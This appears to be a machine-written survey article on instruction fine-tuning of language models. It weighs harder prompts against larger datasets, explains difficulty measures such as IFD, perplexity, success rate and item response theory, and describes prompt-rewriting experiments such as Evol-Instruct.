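# Whether Harder Prompts Matter More Than Dataset Size in Instruction Fine-Tuning

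## Instruction fine-tuning and the case for harder prompts

Instruction fine-tuning is the stage of training in which a language model learns to answer requests. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but it may follow a question with more questions, because questions on the web often come in lists. Instruction fine-tuning turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on prompts (requests to the model) paired with good responses.

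Researchers disagree about which examples to use for instruction fine-tuning. Some argue that a model learns more from a few hard prompts, whose responses require reasoning, than from many easy ones. Others think the most important factor is the number of examples, the range of requests, or how closely the responses match what the base model would have written.

### How supervised fine-tuning works

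The usual method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, describes it as imitation: the developer shows the model good examples, and the model learns to reproduce them. Suppose that the example response has T tokens. The model assigns each of them a probability, given the prompt and the response so far; call these probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_T. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss

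$$L = -\frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \cdots + \log p_T}{T},$$

which is the average negative log-probability of the response tokens. A token that the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum. A token at 0.05 adds about 3. Pretraining uses the same loss at a much larger scale, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out.

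In SFT, the prompt's own tokens usually do not count toward the loss. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) masks these tokens, so the model learns to answer prompts rather than write them. It also uses a plain sum for the loss, while *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides by T, as above. A plain sum gives more weight to long responses, which hard prompts tend to have.

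Fine-tuning examples come from people, users' logs and other models. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Instruct*, mention OpenAssistant, for which 13,000 annotators produced more than 10,000 dialogues, and ShareGPT, a site where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. A teacher model, usually stronger than the one being trained, is a cheaper source and can write the responses and often the prompts. GPT-4, for example, wrote the responses in one widely used set of 52,000 examples. Zhao and colleagues add that prompts written by people tend to be easy. That is one reason to generate harder ones with methods such as Evol-Instruct, in which a model rewrites existing prompts.

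### What "harder" and "more" can mean

Tree-Instruct, another rewriting method, has GPT-4 parse a prompt into a tree that represents its meaning, add a set number of nouns or verbs as new nodes, and turn the larger tree back into a sentence. For example, adding ten nodes to the prompt "Implementing effective strategies to curb environmental pollutants in the atmosphere" produces a request for strategies at different altitudes that cut emissions from factories and vehicles, together with monitoring by specialized equipment and strict enforcement of environmental rules.

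The longer version has more parts, but a model may not fail on it more often, since the added detail also supplies an outline for the answer. "Harder" can mean that a prompt carries more constraints, which are requirements on the response such as a length limit or a word that must appear. It can also mean that the answer takes more steps of reasoning, as when a word problem needs fourteen arithmetic operations instead of six, or that a model has a lower success rate, the share of its sampled responses that are correct. Constraints and reasoning steps are part of a prompt's complexity, which is a property of its content, while success rate measures difficulty, which changes with the model.

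In mathematics, these quantities often rise together. Liu and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter model attempt each problem in a large dataset 32 times, and it succeeded less often on problems with longer reference solutions. In other tasks, a study can raise one quantity without raising the others. A request for a paragraph without the letter "e" has one constraint and needs almost no reasoning, yet small models often fail it. Adding 30 one-digit numbers takes many steps, but each step is easy.

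"Scale" is equally vague. Most papers count examples, meaning prompt-response pairs, but examples differ greatly in length. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, adding ten nodes raised the average length from 186 tokens to 607, so a thousand hard examples contained over three times as much text as a thousand easy ones. The number of examples can also exceed the number of distinct prompts, because many datasets reuse the same prompts with different responses. In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) assembled one pool of 1.03 million pairs that had only about 350,000 distinct prompts.

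Dataset size also differs from the amount of training. Kopiczko and colleagues held the number of parameter updates fixed and trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo3-7B, either once on 51,200 examples or 32 times on 1,600 of them. Average accuracy on three sets of hard reasoning questions was 39% with the small set and 17% with the large one. Part of the gap had little to do with reasoning. The models finished only 24% of their responses after a single pass, against 89% after 32 passes, and an unfinished response has no final answer to score. Still, comparing a small hard set with a large easy one can mislead if the small set was also repeated more times.

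### The claim and the reasoning behind it

The case for harder prompts has a strong form and a weak one. In the strong form, fewer hard prompts beat more easy ones when both sets have the same number of training tokens. Zhao and colleagues draw this conclusion from a comparison of 1,000 enlarged prompts with 4,000 originals of about the same total length. Matching tokens matters because, with equal numbers of examples, some of the hard set's advantage would come from having more text.

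The weak form of the claim is that difficulty adds something that size does not. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) take this position in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets*. They argue that models still struggle with complex instructions and rare subjects even though datasets have grown to tens of millions of examples, and that the remedy is "depth" (more complex prompts) together with wider coverage. In their comparison, a Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned on 6.47 million examples from one dataset won 9% of its contests on the chatbot test AlpacaEval, while the same base model fine-tuned on 300,000 examples from another won almost 23%. Size was clearly not enough, but the two datasets differ in much besides difficulty, including the style and quality of their responses, so the comparison cannot show that harder prompts caused the gap.

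The argument that hard prompts teach more starts from pretraining. A base model has already absorbed an enormous amount of ordinary explanation, summary and conversation, so it can produce easy behavior with little help, and an easy example mostly repeats what it would have done anyway. Such an example changes the model little, because the loss pushes up the score of each correct token in proportion to one minus the probability the model already gives it. That quantity is 0.1 when the probability is 0.9, and 0.95 when the probability is 0.05. For this reason, two small reasoning datasets, LIMO and s1, exclude problems that the base model could already solve. Wu (2026), in the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs*, lists "insufficiently challenging" data among the persistent defects of fine-tuning sets and blames it for weak generalization.

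The argument has a gap, though, because the loss depends on how surprising the response is, and an easy prompt can have a surprising response. A base model may be able to generate a correct omelette recipe and still give low probability to the tone and layout of an assistant's version. Large updates also aren't always useful, since errors in the data and solutions far beyond the model's ability produce large losses too.

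### LIMA and the style-and-format hypothesis

The belief that a small fine-tuning set can be enough owes much to *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces of short fiction from Reddit and 50 items from a collection of language tasks, and wrote the remaining 200 examples themselves. Human judges then compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other systems on 300 prompts. The judges rated LIMA's response as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

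Zhou and colleagues explained the result with the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small fine-tuning set should be enough. Smaller experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model were consistent with this. Using sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the grades that ChatGPT gave the model's responses, but filtering the examples for quality raised the grades by half a point on a six-point scale. Training on varied Stack Exchange questions also led to higher grades than training on an equal number of wikiHow's uniform "how to" titles, though Zhou and colleagues concede that the two sources differ in other ways.

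None of this was evidence for using hard prompts. Zhou and colleagues selected for quality and variety, and many of their prompts were easy; the wikiHow titles average 12 tokens. The hypothesis also fits poorly with the strong claim, because if fine-tuning teaches only format, an easy prompt with a well-made response should teach it about as well as a hard one.

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) similarly reported that 9,000 examples from one dataset produced a better chatbot than 450,000 from another. It also found that a strong score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not predict strong chatbot performance, or the reverse. The paper concluded that a dataset's suitability for the task matters more than its size.

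Later work narrowed the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned several model families on growing sets of examples for mathematics, coding, multi-step question answering and instruction following. Accuracy rose as a power law in the number of examples. Most formatting errors disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the set grew. They also fine-tuned one Llama-3-8B model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 grade-school math problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the math test and the math-trained model solved 46.5%, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA model's responses 84% of the time. A test that favors style can therefore make 1,000 examples look sufficient even when the model has not learned the skill.

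Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, think both sides were arguing over undefined terms. They propose measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. The program may contain training data, a few changed parameters or a prompt. Programs could get strong performance from a model that had only been pretrained, but they could need to be megabytes to gigabytes long. After post-training (fine-tuning and the stages that follow it), far shorter programs reached the same performance. On this account, the ability is in the base model, as Zhou and colleagues supposed, but drawing it out can take a lot of information.

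Evidence from inside the models is similarly mixed. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared what simple classifiers could read from models' internal states with the models' answers. Several base models represented whether a negated sentence was true but still answered badly, and post-training fixed their answers. On average, though, post-training made models worse at judging whether a person or an AI had written a text. Laubrock considers the findings largely consistent with the hypothesis, since post-training changed the representation of the text little. But the change in how models used that representation was not confined to the last stages of processing, and it could make a judgment considerably better or worse.

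### The rival views

In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) report experiments with up to 889,000 examples. They judge a fine-tuning set by the highest level a model can reach after subsequent reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). They argue that, in mathematics, the amount of data is the main determinant of that level and difficulty acts as a multiplier. This contradicts "less is more" but is compatible with the weak claim.

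Advocates of coverage object to choosing examples by difficulty. Coverage is how fully a training set represents the range of requests in the pool it came from. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, accept the intuition that harder examples are more informative, and that it has worked well for small classification models. But the hardest examples in a pool tend to come from a few parts of it, so a model trained only on them sees a restricted part of the task. A random sample keeps the pool's proportions, and in their experiments it often did as well as selection by difficulty scores or better.

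The third rival is how well the responses fit the model. Zhang and colleagues argue that, because fine-tuning data are tiny beside pretraining data, responses unlike anything the base model would write can distort what it has learned, causing it to forget abilities or pick up accidental patterns. For each prompt, they therefore collect responses from several teacher models and keep the one to which the base model gives the highest probability. Models fine-tuned on these responses beat models fine-tuned on the strongest teacher's responses by up to 13.8 points on average. This is a problem for the argument from surprise, because the responses that improved the models most were those with the smallest loss. It is not a direct objection to hard prompts, since Zhang and colleagues varied only the responses, and a developer could still pair hard prompts with responses that fit. Liu and colleagues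 suspect that much of the wider disagreement comes from ignoring the data budget, and argue that the best level of difficulty rises as the budget grows.

### Three common tests

Many of these disagreements depend on how researchers score the fine-tuned model. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts that resemble what users typed into an early chatbot demonstration. The tested model and a fixed baseline model both respond to each prompt, and a GPT-4 model judges which response is better. The score is the win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model. Win rates against different baselines are not comparable. Zhao and colleagues used OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 as the baseline, while later versions of AlpacaEval use GPT-4 Turbo.

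The judge also favors long responses. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that one GPT-4 model's win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. To correct for this, they fit a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the prompt, then set the length difference to zero. The same model's score then ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the ranking of models agreed more closely with human votes. The bias is a particular problem for studies of hard prompts, which usually come with longer responses. A model trained on these may write longer responses itself, and its uncorrected win rate can rise for that reason alone.

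MT-Bench also uses GPT-4 as a judge, grading each response from 1 to 10. It has 80 two-turn conversations in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. With so few questions, small score differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

IFEval scores responses with short programs instead of a judge. Its roughly 500 prompts contain constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum word count, a forbidden word or a required format, and the score is the share of constraints, or of whole prompts, that the model satisfies. A response can pass every check and still be useless as an answer. Harder prompts in IFEval are mainly those with more constraints, so a training set full of constraints resembles the test, and gains on IFEval may not carry over to mathematics or open conversation.

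## How the difficulty of a prompt is measured

Researchers have no standard measure of difficulty. Many studies, like Wu's survey, use complexity as a stand-in because it does not depend on the model and so is easier to measure. For example, counting the reasoning steps in each prompt shows which prompts are more complex, but showing that they are harder for a given model requires separate evidence.

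About a dozen measures are in use. Some need only the prompt, while others need the example response or a model's attempts at an answer.

### Counting the parts of a prompt

The cheapest measure is the prompt's length, and it is a poor one. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used word counts to predict how hard students had found problems from American mathematics competitions. The predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the students' results. (A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the problems in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.)

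Other counts are meant to capture content. One is the number of nodes in the semantic tree that Tree-Instruct builds. "Describe a river" has two main nodes, "describe" and "river", while "Describe a polluted river to a child" has four. Another is the number of constraints. "Describe a river in under 50 words, without the word 'water', and end with a question" has three. A weakness of both counts is that they give every part the same weight. The 50-word limit is easy to meet, while many small models would fail to write every sentence in exactly nine words, yet each requirement adds one to the constraint count.

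InsTag scores a prompt by counting the tags for its topics and purposes. Its developers had ChatGPT tag prompts, then trained a smaller model to do the same. A request to repair a database query and explain the repair in French might get three tags (debugging, databases and translation). The count rises with the number of different things a prompt combines, so a very hard problem in a single field can get a low score.

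### Asking a language model for a rating

In direct scoring, a researcher asks a strong model how difficult each prompt is. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* that ChatGPT gave most examples similar scores when it rated them one at a time. If nearly every prompt gets a 3 out of 5, a researcher cannot use the scores to pick out the hardest tenth.

Their own method, part of a data-selection system called Deita, makes the comparison easier. They took 2,000 prompts from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples, and had ChatGPT rewrite each one five times in succession. The rewrites added constraints, made the request more specific or called for more reasoning steps. ChatGPT then ranked and scored all six versions of a prompt together, which brought out small differences. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict these scores from the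 prompt alone, so they could score a large pool without ChatGPT.

The trained scorer is much cheaper, but it gives high scores to prompts that resemble ones ChatGPT has rewritten several times. A short, deep question, such as a one-line conjecture in number theory, does not resemble those prompts. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also score each turn of a conversation separately and add up the results, so a long chat made of easy turns can outscore a single hard request.

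### Perplexity and the loss on the response

Perplexity measures difficulty from a model's own loss, so it needs no outside rater. It is the exponential of the average loss per token. If the average loss on a response is 0.7, the perplexity is about 2, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. An average loss of 2.3 gives a perplexity of about 10.

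Researchers usually compute perplexity on the response, so it measures the prompt only indirectly. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that the examples with the highest perplexity tended to have very short responses. This is unsurprising because a single unlikely token has more effect on a short response. If the model gives a one-token response a probability of 0.01, the perplexity is 100, but one such token in a 200-token response would barely move the average. Wu adds that high perplexity can reflect an unfamiliar domain, and the survey lists perplexity as an indicator of poor quality as well as of difficulty.

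### The Instruction-Following Difficulty score

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, proposed the Instruction-Following Difficulty score (IFD) to deal with part of this problem. A response may have a high loss because its text is unusual, whatever the prompt was. They therefore measure the loss on the answer twice, with and without the prompt, and take the ratio:

$$\text{IFD}(Q, A) = \frac{L(A \mid Q)}{L(A)}.$$

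Here L(A | Q) is the model's average loss per token on the answer A given the prompt Q, and L(A) is the same average without the prompt.

Suppose the loss on an answer is 2.0 without the prompt and 1.2 with it. The IFD is 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.6, and the prompt raises the typical probability of each token from about 0.14 to 0.30. If another answer also has a loss of 2.0 without its prompt but 1.8 with it, the IFD is 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.9, and the typical probability rises only from about 0.14 to 0.17. Li and colleagues consider the second prompt harder because it helped the model less in producing the answer.

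IFD can reverse a ranking by loss. An answer with a loss of 0.9 with the prompt and 1.0 without it has an IFD of 0.9, and an answer with losses of 1.8 and 3.0 has an IFD of 0.6. The first answer has half the loss of the second when the prompt is included, but it is harder by IFD.

A high IFD does not necessarily mean a hard prompt. When a request to prove a theorem is paired with a correct proof, a weak model may fail to connect the two, so the request does little to help it predict the proof and the score is high. The score would also be high if the same request were paired with an answer about something else. An easy, open-ended prompt can score high too. "Write a short story" is easy to follow, but it gives almost no information about which story comes next. Long answers can have the same effect, since their first few sentences reveal the subject and leave the prompt little to add.

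Li and colleagues deal with the worst mismatches by discarding examples with an IFD above 1. A prompt should normally make its answer easier to predict, so a score above 1, which means the prompt made the answer less likely, suggests that the two do not belong together. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which selects examples for writing Verilog (a language for describing electronic circuits), discards everything at 1 or above and recommends this cutoff because it needs no tuning. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) applies the same cutoff, then keeps the highest-scoring tenth of the remaining examples, about 1.75 million.

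The cutoff removes only some bad answers. A wrong answer on the right topic can easily score 0.9, because the prompt still makes its vocabulary more predictable. Keeping the top tenth of scores below 1 selects the examples nearest the cutoff, where hard prompts and poor answers are difficult to tell apart. This may be why training on high-IFD examples from a lower-quality pool gave much worse results than training on random ones in Liu, Zeng and colleagues' comparison.

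The score also depends on which model computes it. Li and colleagues first train the base model for one pass over about 1,000 examples, ten from each of 100 clusters of similar prompts, so that it has some ability to follow instructions before scoring. They note that later work found this step unnecessary with a suitable prompt format, and that small models gave scores consistent with those of larger ones.

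### How a model learns each example

Other measures of difficulty come from observing a model during training. Most were developed for classification, where the correct response is a single label. Pandia and colleagues adapted several of them to responses that are many tokens long.

For confidence and variability, they compute the typical probability that the model gives to the response's tokens after each epoch, or full pass over the data. (It is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so length does not lower it automatically.) If this value is q₁ after the first epoch, q₂ after the second, and so on up to q_E, then

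$$\text{confidence} = \mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} q_e, \qquad \text{variability} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(q_e-\mu)^2}.$$

Either low confidence or high variability counts as difficulty, and the two measures can rank examples in opposite orders. If the values for one response are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 over three epochs, its confidence (the mean) is 0.5 and its variability (the standard deviation) is about 0.24. Another response stays at 0.1 throughout, so its confidence is 0.1 and its variability is zero. The second example is harder by confidence, since the model never learns it, but as easy as possible by variability, since its value never changes.

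Variance of gradients measures how much the model's sensitivity to the prompt varies during training. At several points in training, the researcher computes how much the scores of the response's tokens would change if the model's representation of each prompt word shifted slightly. This sensitivity should settle early for easy examples but keep changing for hard ones, which gives the hard ones a high variance.

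Usable information is close in spirit to IFD. The researcher fine-tunes one copy of the model on the normal examples and another on the same responses with the prompts left blank, then compares the probabilities that the two copies give to a response y:

$$\text{PVI}(x, y) = \log_2 P_{\text{with prompt}}(y \mid x) - \log_2 P_{\text{blank}}(y).$$

Pointwise V-usable information (PVI) measures, in bits, how much a prompt raises the probability of the correct response. A prompt that raises it from 1/8 to 1/2 provides two bits. If the probability stays at 1/8, the prompt provides none, and the example counts as difficult.

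PVI and IFD both compare a response with and without its prompt, but they can rank examples differently because Pandia and colleagues use the probability of the whole response, whereas IFD uses an average per token. For simplicity, suppose the losses in the two earlier IFD examples also apply here. For the answer with an IFD of 0.6, the prompt lowers the loss by 0.8 nats per token, or about 12 bits in total if the answer has ten tokens. For the answer with an IFD of 0.9, the prompt lowers the loss by only 0.2 nats per token, but the total is about 29 bits if the answer has a hundred tokens. PVI therefore ranks the short answer as more difficult, the reverse of IFD's ranking. This matters less in multiple-choice tasks, where all responses are short.

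Mekala, Nguyen and Shang (2024), in *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data*, measure how early a model learns an example. If P₀ is the response's perplexity before training, P₁ its perplexity after the first epoch and Pₙ its perplexity at the end, the "learning percentage" for the first epoch is

$$\frac{P_0 - P_1}{P_0 - P_n}.$$

If the perplexity goes from 20 to 8, then 6, then 5, the model has made 80% of its progress (12 of 15 points) in the first epoch, and the example counts as easy. If it goes from 20 to 17, then 11, then 5, the model has made only 20% of its progress in the first epoch, and the example counts as hard.

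All these measures require a training run on the data before anyone can decide which data to train on. Mekala and colleagues reduce the computation by using an approximation that needs only one epoch and by scoring with a smaller model. A more basic problem is that a model may also be slow to learn an example because the example's response is wrong.

### Success rate

Success rate is the most direct measure of difficulty. Researchers estimate it by sampling several responses and checking the final answers, but the estimate can be rough when there are few samples. For a problem that a model solves half the time, five samples give a standard error of about 22 percentage points, and 50 samples give about 7. Lugoloobi and colleagues used 50 samples for their smaller models but only five for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that can reason at length, because sampling from it takes more compute.

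Measured difficulty also depends on what counts as success. A model that solves a problem on 30% of its attempts has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts, so the problem is fairly hard if difficulty is based on single attempts but easy if one success in five is enough. A success rate of zero could mean that the problem is slightly beyond the model, that it is hopelessly beyond it, or that the reference answer is wrong. Requests for a poem or advice have no single correct answer to check.

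A success rate also depends on which model attempts the problem. In their 2026 study of data difficulty, Liu and colleagues used success rates from a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model that could run code, while the main models they trained had 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. A problem that the large model solves every time may still be far too hard for the smaller ones.

### The length of the reasoning trace

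Many studies treat a longer reasoning trace, the written working before the final answer, as a sign of a harder problem. Liu and colleagues sorted mathematics problems into seven groups by the length of the reference solution, from under 1,000 tokens to between 16,000 and 20,000. Length is easy to compute and needs no further sampling, but some teacher models write more than others, and a simple solution can be long because it includes a lot of checking and repetition.

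Jung and Jung (2025), in *Reasoning Steps as Curriculum*, argue instead for having a teacher model solve each problem in numbered steps and using the number of steps, k, as the difficulty. To correct for wordiness, they also propose dividing k by log(1 + t), where t is the number of tokens in the solution. With natural logarithms, a six-step solution scores 1.0 at 400 tokens and 0.72 at 4,000.

Jung and Jung argue that a measure of difficulty should describe the task. A model's loss, they say, also reflects the model's own limitations, and it changes as training proceeds. But those limitations also matter to someone choosing data to train a particular model. Jung and Jung offer no experiments, so they have not tested their central premise that problems needing deeper thought from people will also be harder for models.

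### Human results and item response theory

Some datasets come with human judgments of difficulty, such as a school grade or an expert's rating. A better source is the record of who answered what correctly. The raw share of correct answers can mislead, because a question that only strong students attempted will look easier than it is. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, corrects for this by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability that a test-taker with ability θ correctly answers a question with difficulty β is

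$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}.$$

A student with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, 50% at difficulty 1, and 12% at difficulty 3. The fitting procedure searches for the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the recorded answers.

The test-takers can also be models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) fitted the Rasch model to the published answers of between 4,354 and 5,870 models on each of six benchmarks. Newer models not used in the fitting were also less accurate on questions with higher estimated difficulty, so the estimates applied beyond the original group. They still describe difficulty for a population of models, and a particular model may have unusual strengths.

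### Whether the measures agree

In mathematics, several measures of difficulty do tend to agree. Liu and colleagues found that problems with longer solutions tend to have lower success rates, though they show this only as a trend in a graph and give no correlation. They also repeated their main experiment with loss and with failure rate in place of length, and the best level of difficulty again rose with the size of the training set. This supports their conclusion, but it doesn't show that the three measures would select the same problems.

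Kordi and colleagues tested agreement more directly by comparing their model-based difficulty with question length, answer length, number of reasoning steps, school grade and expert ratings. The two strongest positive rank correlations were 0.56, for answer length on MATH (a set of competition problems), and 0.49, for reasoning steps on GSM8K (a set of grade-school word problems). But the number of steps had a correlation of only −0.08 with difficulty on MATH, and answer length had weak negative correlations with difficulty on MMLU-Pro (−0.28), a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, and on IFEval. The trend that Liu and colleagues report is therefore plausible for mathematics, but it is a poor reason to use length as a measure of difficulty elsewhere.

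Human difficulty may also match model difficulty less closely when models reason for longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues used competition problems with difficulty scores based on students' results. They trained a simple linear predictor, called a probe, to estimate a model's chance of success from its internal activity before it began to answer. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation between human difficulty and the difficulty predicted by the probe was about 0.65 when the model reasoned briefly and about 0.45 when it reasoned at length. Some of this drop could come from the probe, whose predictions also became less accurate. Their correlation with the model's measured success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40. Even so, the probe predicted the model's failures better than human difficulty did at every level of reasoning.

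In the same experiment, the model wrote longer traces for problems that people found harder, even when it could solve them reliably. Longer traces also went with lower success overall, as in Liu and colleagues' data. Trace length therefore gave some indication of how hard a problem was for the model, but it partly reflected what people find hard.

Ratings by language models can be much further off. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, Tabib and Deedar (2025) asked GPT-4o to label 1,825 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode as easy, medium or hard. Its labels matched LeetCode's 38% of the time, little better than the third expected from random guessing. Of the 385 problems that LeetCode labels hard, GPT-4o called 321 easy and only 21 hard. Tabib and Deedar then had it write 385 new hard problems and, in a separate request, label them. It called 384 medium and one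 hard.

The LeetCode test was demanding because Tabib and Deedar had removed or paraphrased numerical details such as the maximum input size, which often determine whether a simple program is fast enough or a cleverer one is needed. A conventional classifier that had those details, along with the share of correct user submissions, reached 86%. No one independently checked how hard GPT-4o's own problems were, so "medium" may have been a fair label for many of them. In that case, GPT-4o failed to write hard problems, which is no better for a developer who asks a model for hard prompts and assumes that it has supplied them.

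In a different setting, the number of reasoning steps a question required was a poor predictor of model accuracy. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, wrote 406 questions about Indian financial regulations and labeled them by the reasoning they required. Easy questions needed one step, medium ones several clauses or a calculation, and hard ones several documents or complex arithmetic. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the twelve models tested. Averaged over all twelve, it was about 80% at each level. One model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, scored 79% on the easy questions and 91% on the hard ones.

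With only 64 hard questions, differences of a few points for a single model mean little, and Pall shows that strict answer matching affected some models' scores more than others'. But the lack of any overall trend is hard to explain by chance alone. Pall suggests that the hard questions usually stated the chain of rules to follow, while a medium question often depended on one easily missed qualification.

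Models from the same family agree on difficulty more than these different measures do. Mekala and colleagues ranked examples by learning percentage and compared the models' rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and rises with the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order. Tau was 0.52 between a model with 350 million parameters and one with 13 billion, which means they ordered about three pairs in four the same way. It was 0.78 between the 7-billion and 13-billion versions of Llama 2, or almost nine pairs in ten. A small model can therefore give a usable ranking for a larger model in the same family, at least on the two general instruction datasets they tested. It is less clear that the ranking would hold for a model with different pretraining.

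### What each measure suits

The choice of measure depends on the kind of prompt and the researcher's budget. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, considered rating by outside models too expensive for pools of a million examples, and tested only methods in which a model scores its own training data. Most of these methods barely improved on random selection.

| Measure | What it requires | What it suits |
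|---|---|---|
| Nodes, constraints or tags | A model to parse or tag each prompt | Experiments that change one property of a prompt and hold the rest fixed |
| A language model's rating | A strong model, or a scorer trained on its ratings | Rough sorting of open-ended prompts with no checkable answer |
| Perplexity or IFD | One or two passes over each response, without sampling | Large pools whose responses someone has already checked for quality |
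| Training dynamics | At least one epoch of training on the pool | Studying what a given model is slow to learn |
| Success rate | Many sampled responses and a way to check them | Mathematics and code, when the aim is to match prompts to one model |
| Trace length or steps | Solutions written in a consistent style | Comparing problems within one mathematics dataset |
| Item response theory | Answers from many people or models | Dividing a benchmark into fine levels of difficulty |

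Two studies that report results for "hard" data may therefore have selected quite different examples, such as prompts with many constraints, long proofs, or answers that the prompt did little to predict. Some papers also describe as quality what others call difficulty. Xia and colleagues, for example, classify both IFD and a plain loss score as measures of data quality.

Difficulty measures that use the response make it harder to test whether harder prompts teach more, because the score can change when the prompt does not. If two teacher models solve the same problem correctly, one in 300 tokens and the other in 3,000, the prompt counts as easy by trace length in one dataset and hard in the other. Perplexity, IFD and the training-dynamics measures can also shift with the response. If examples chosen by one of these scores produce a better model, the improvement may come from the prompts,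 the responses or both, and the experiment has to vary the two separately to find out.

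## Experiments that rewrite prompts to make them harder

The most direct way to test whether models learn more from harder prompts is to rewrite each prompt in an ordinary set to make it more complex, then fine-tune the same base model separately on the originals and the rewrites. Because each harder prompt is a rewrite of an ordinary one, the two sets are the same size and cover roughly the same subjects. Two existing datasets, such as forum questions and olympiad problems, would differ in subject, style and source as well as difficulty.

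A rewritten prompt needs a new response because the old one no longer answers it. An experiment that rewrites prompts therefore changes the responses too, and most doubts about the results concern how much of the improvement comes from the new responses.

### Evol-Instruct

The best-known rewriting method is Evol-Instruct, which *WizardLM* (2023) introduced. The WizardLM team started with Alpaca's 52,000 prompts and had ChatGPT rewrite them over four rounds. In each round, they chose one of six operations at random for each prompt. Five of these make the prompt more complex:

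- adding a constraint;
- "deepening", which extends the depth or breadth of a question;
- replacing general concepts with specific ones;
- asking explicitly for several steps of reasoning;
- adding input to work on, such as a table, a database or a piece of code.

The sixth operation, "in-breadth evolving", has ChatGPT write an entirely new prompt in the same domain. The new prompt should be about as long and as difficult as the old one, but on a rarer subject.

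The team asked ChatGPT to make each prompt only "a bit harder" and to add at most 10 to 20 words, since they expected a training set full of extremely complex prompts to harm generalization. ChatGPT then responded to each new prompt. A filter discarded a rewrite if ChatGPT judged it equivalent to the original, if it copied phrases such as "rewritten prompt" from the instructions, or if the response contained only punctuation and very common words. The filter also discarded a rewrite if the response was under 80 words and contained "sorry", which the team took as a sign that ChatGPT could not handle the prompt. This last rule removes some of the prompts that were hardest for ChatGPT. The earlier version of each discarded prompt went back into the pool for another attempt in the next round.

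The original prompts and the successful rewrites came to 250,000 examples. The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 70,000 of them to make WizardLM, then compared it with Vicuna, a LLaMA model trained on 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT. Ten annotators ranked the models' responses without knowing which model each came from. WizardLM's win rate was 12.4 points higher than Vicuna's on 218 test prompts the team had collected, and 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's own 80 test prompts.

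This comparison controls for the number of examples but little else, because the ShareGPT prompts came from different people with different purposes. The team's comparison with Alpaca is closer to the ideal design. The team replaced Alpaca's original responses with ChatGPT's, so both models trained on responses from ChatGPT, and GPT-4 still graded WizardLM about 6% higher on the team's test. But WizardLM had also trained on more examples and a wider range of prompts.

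### How rewriting adds diversity

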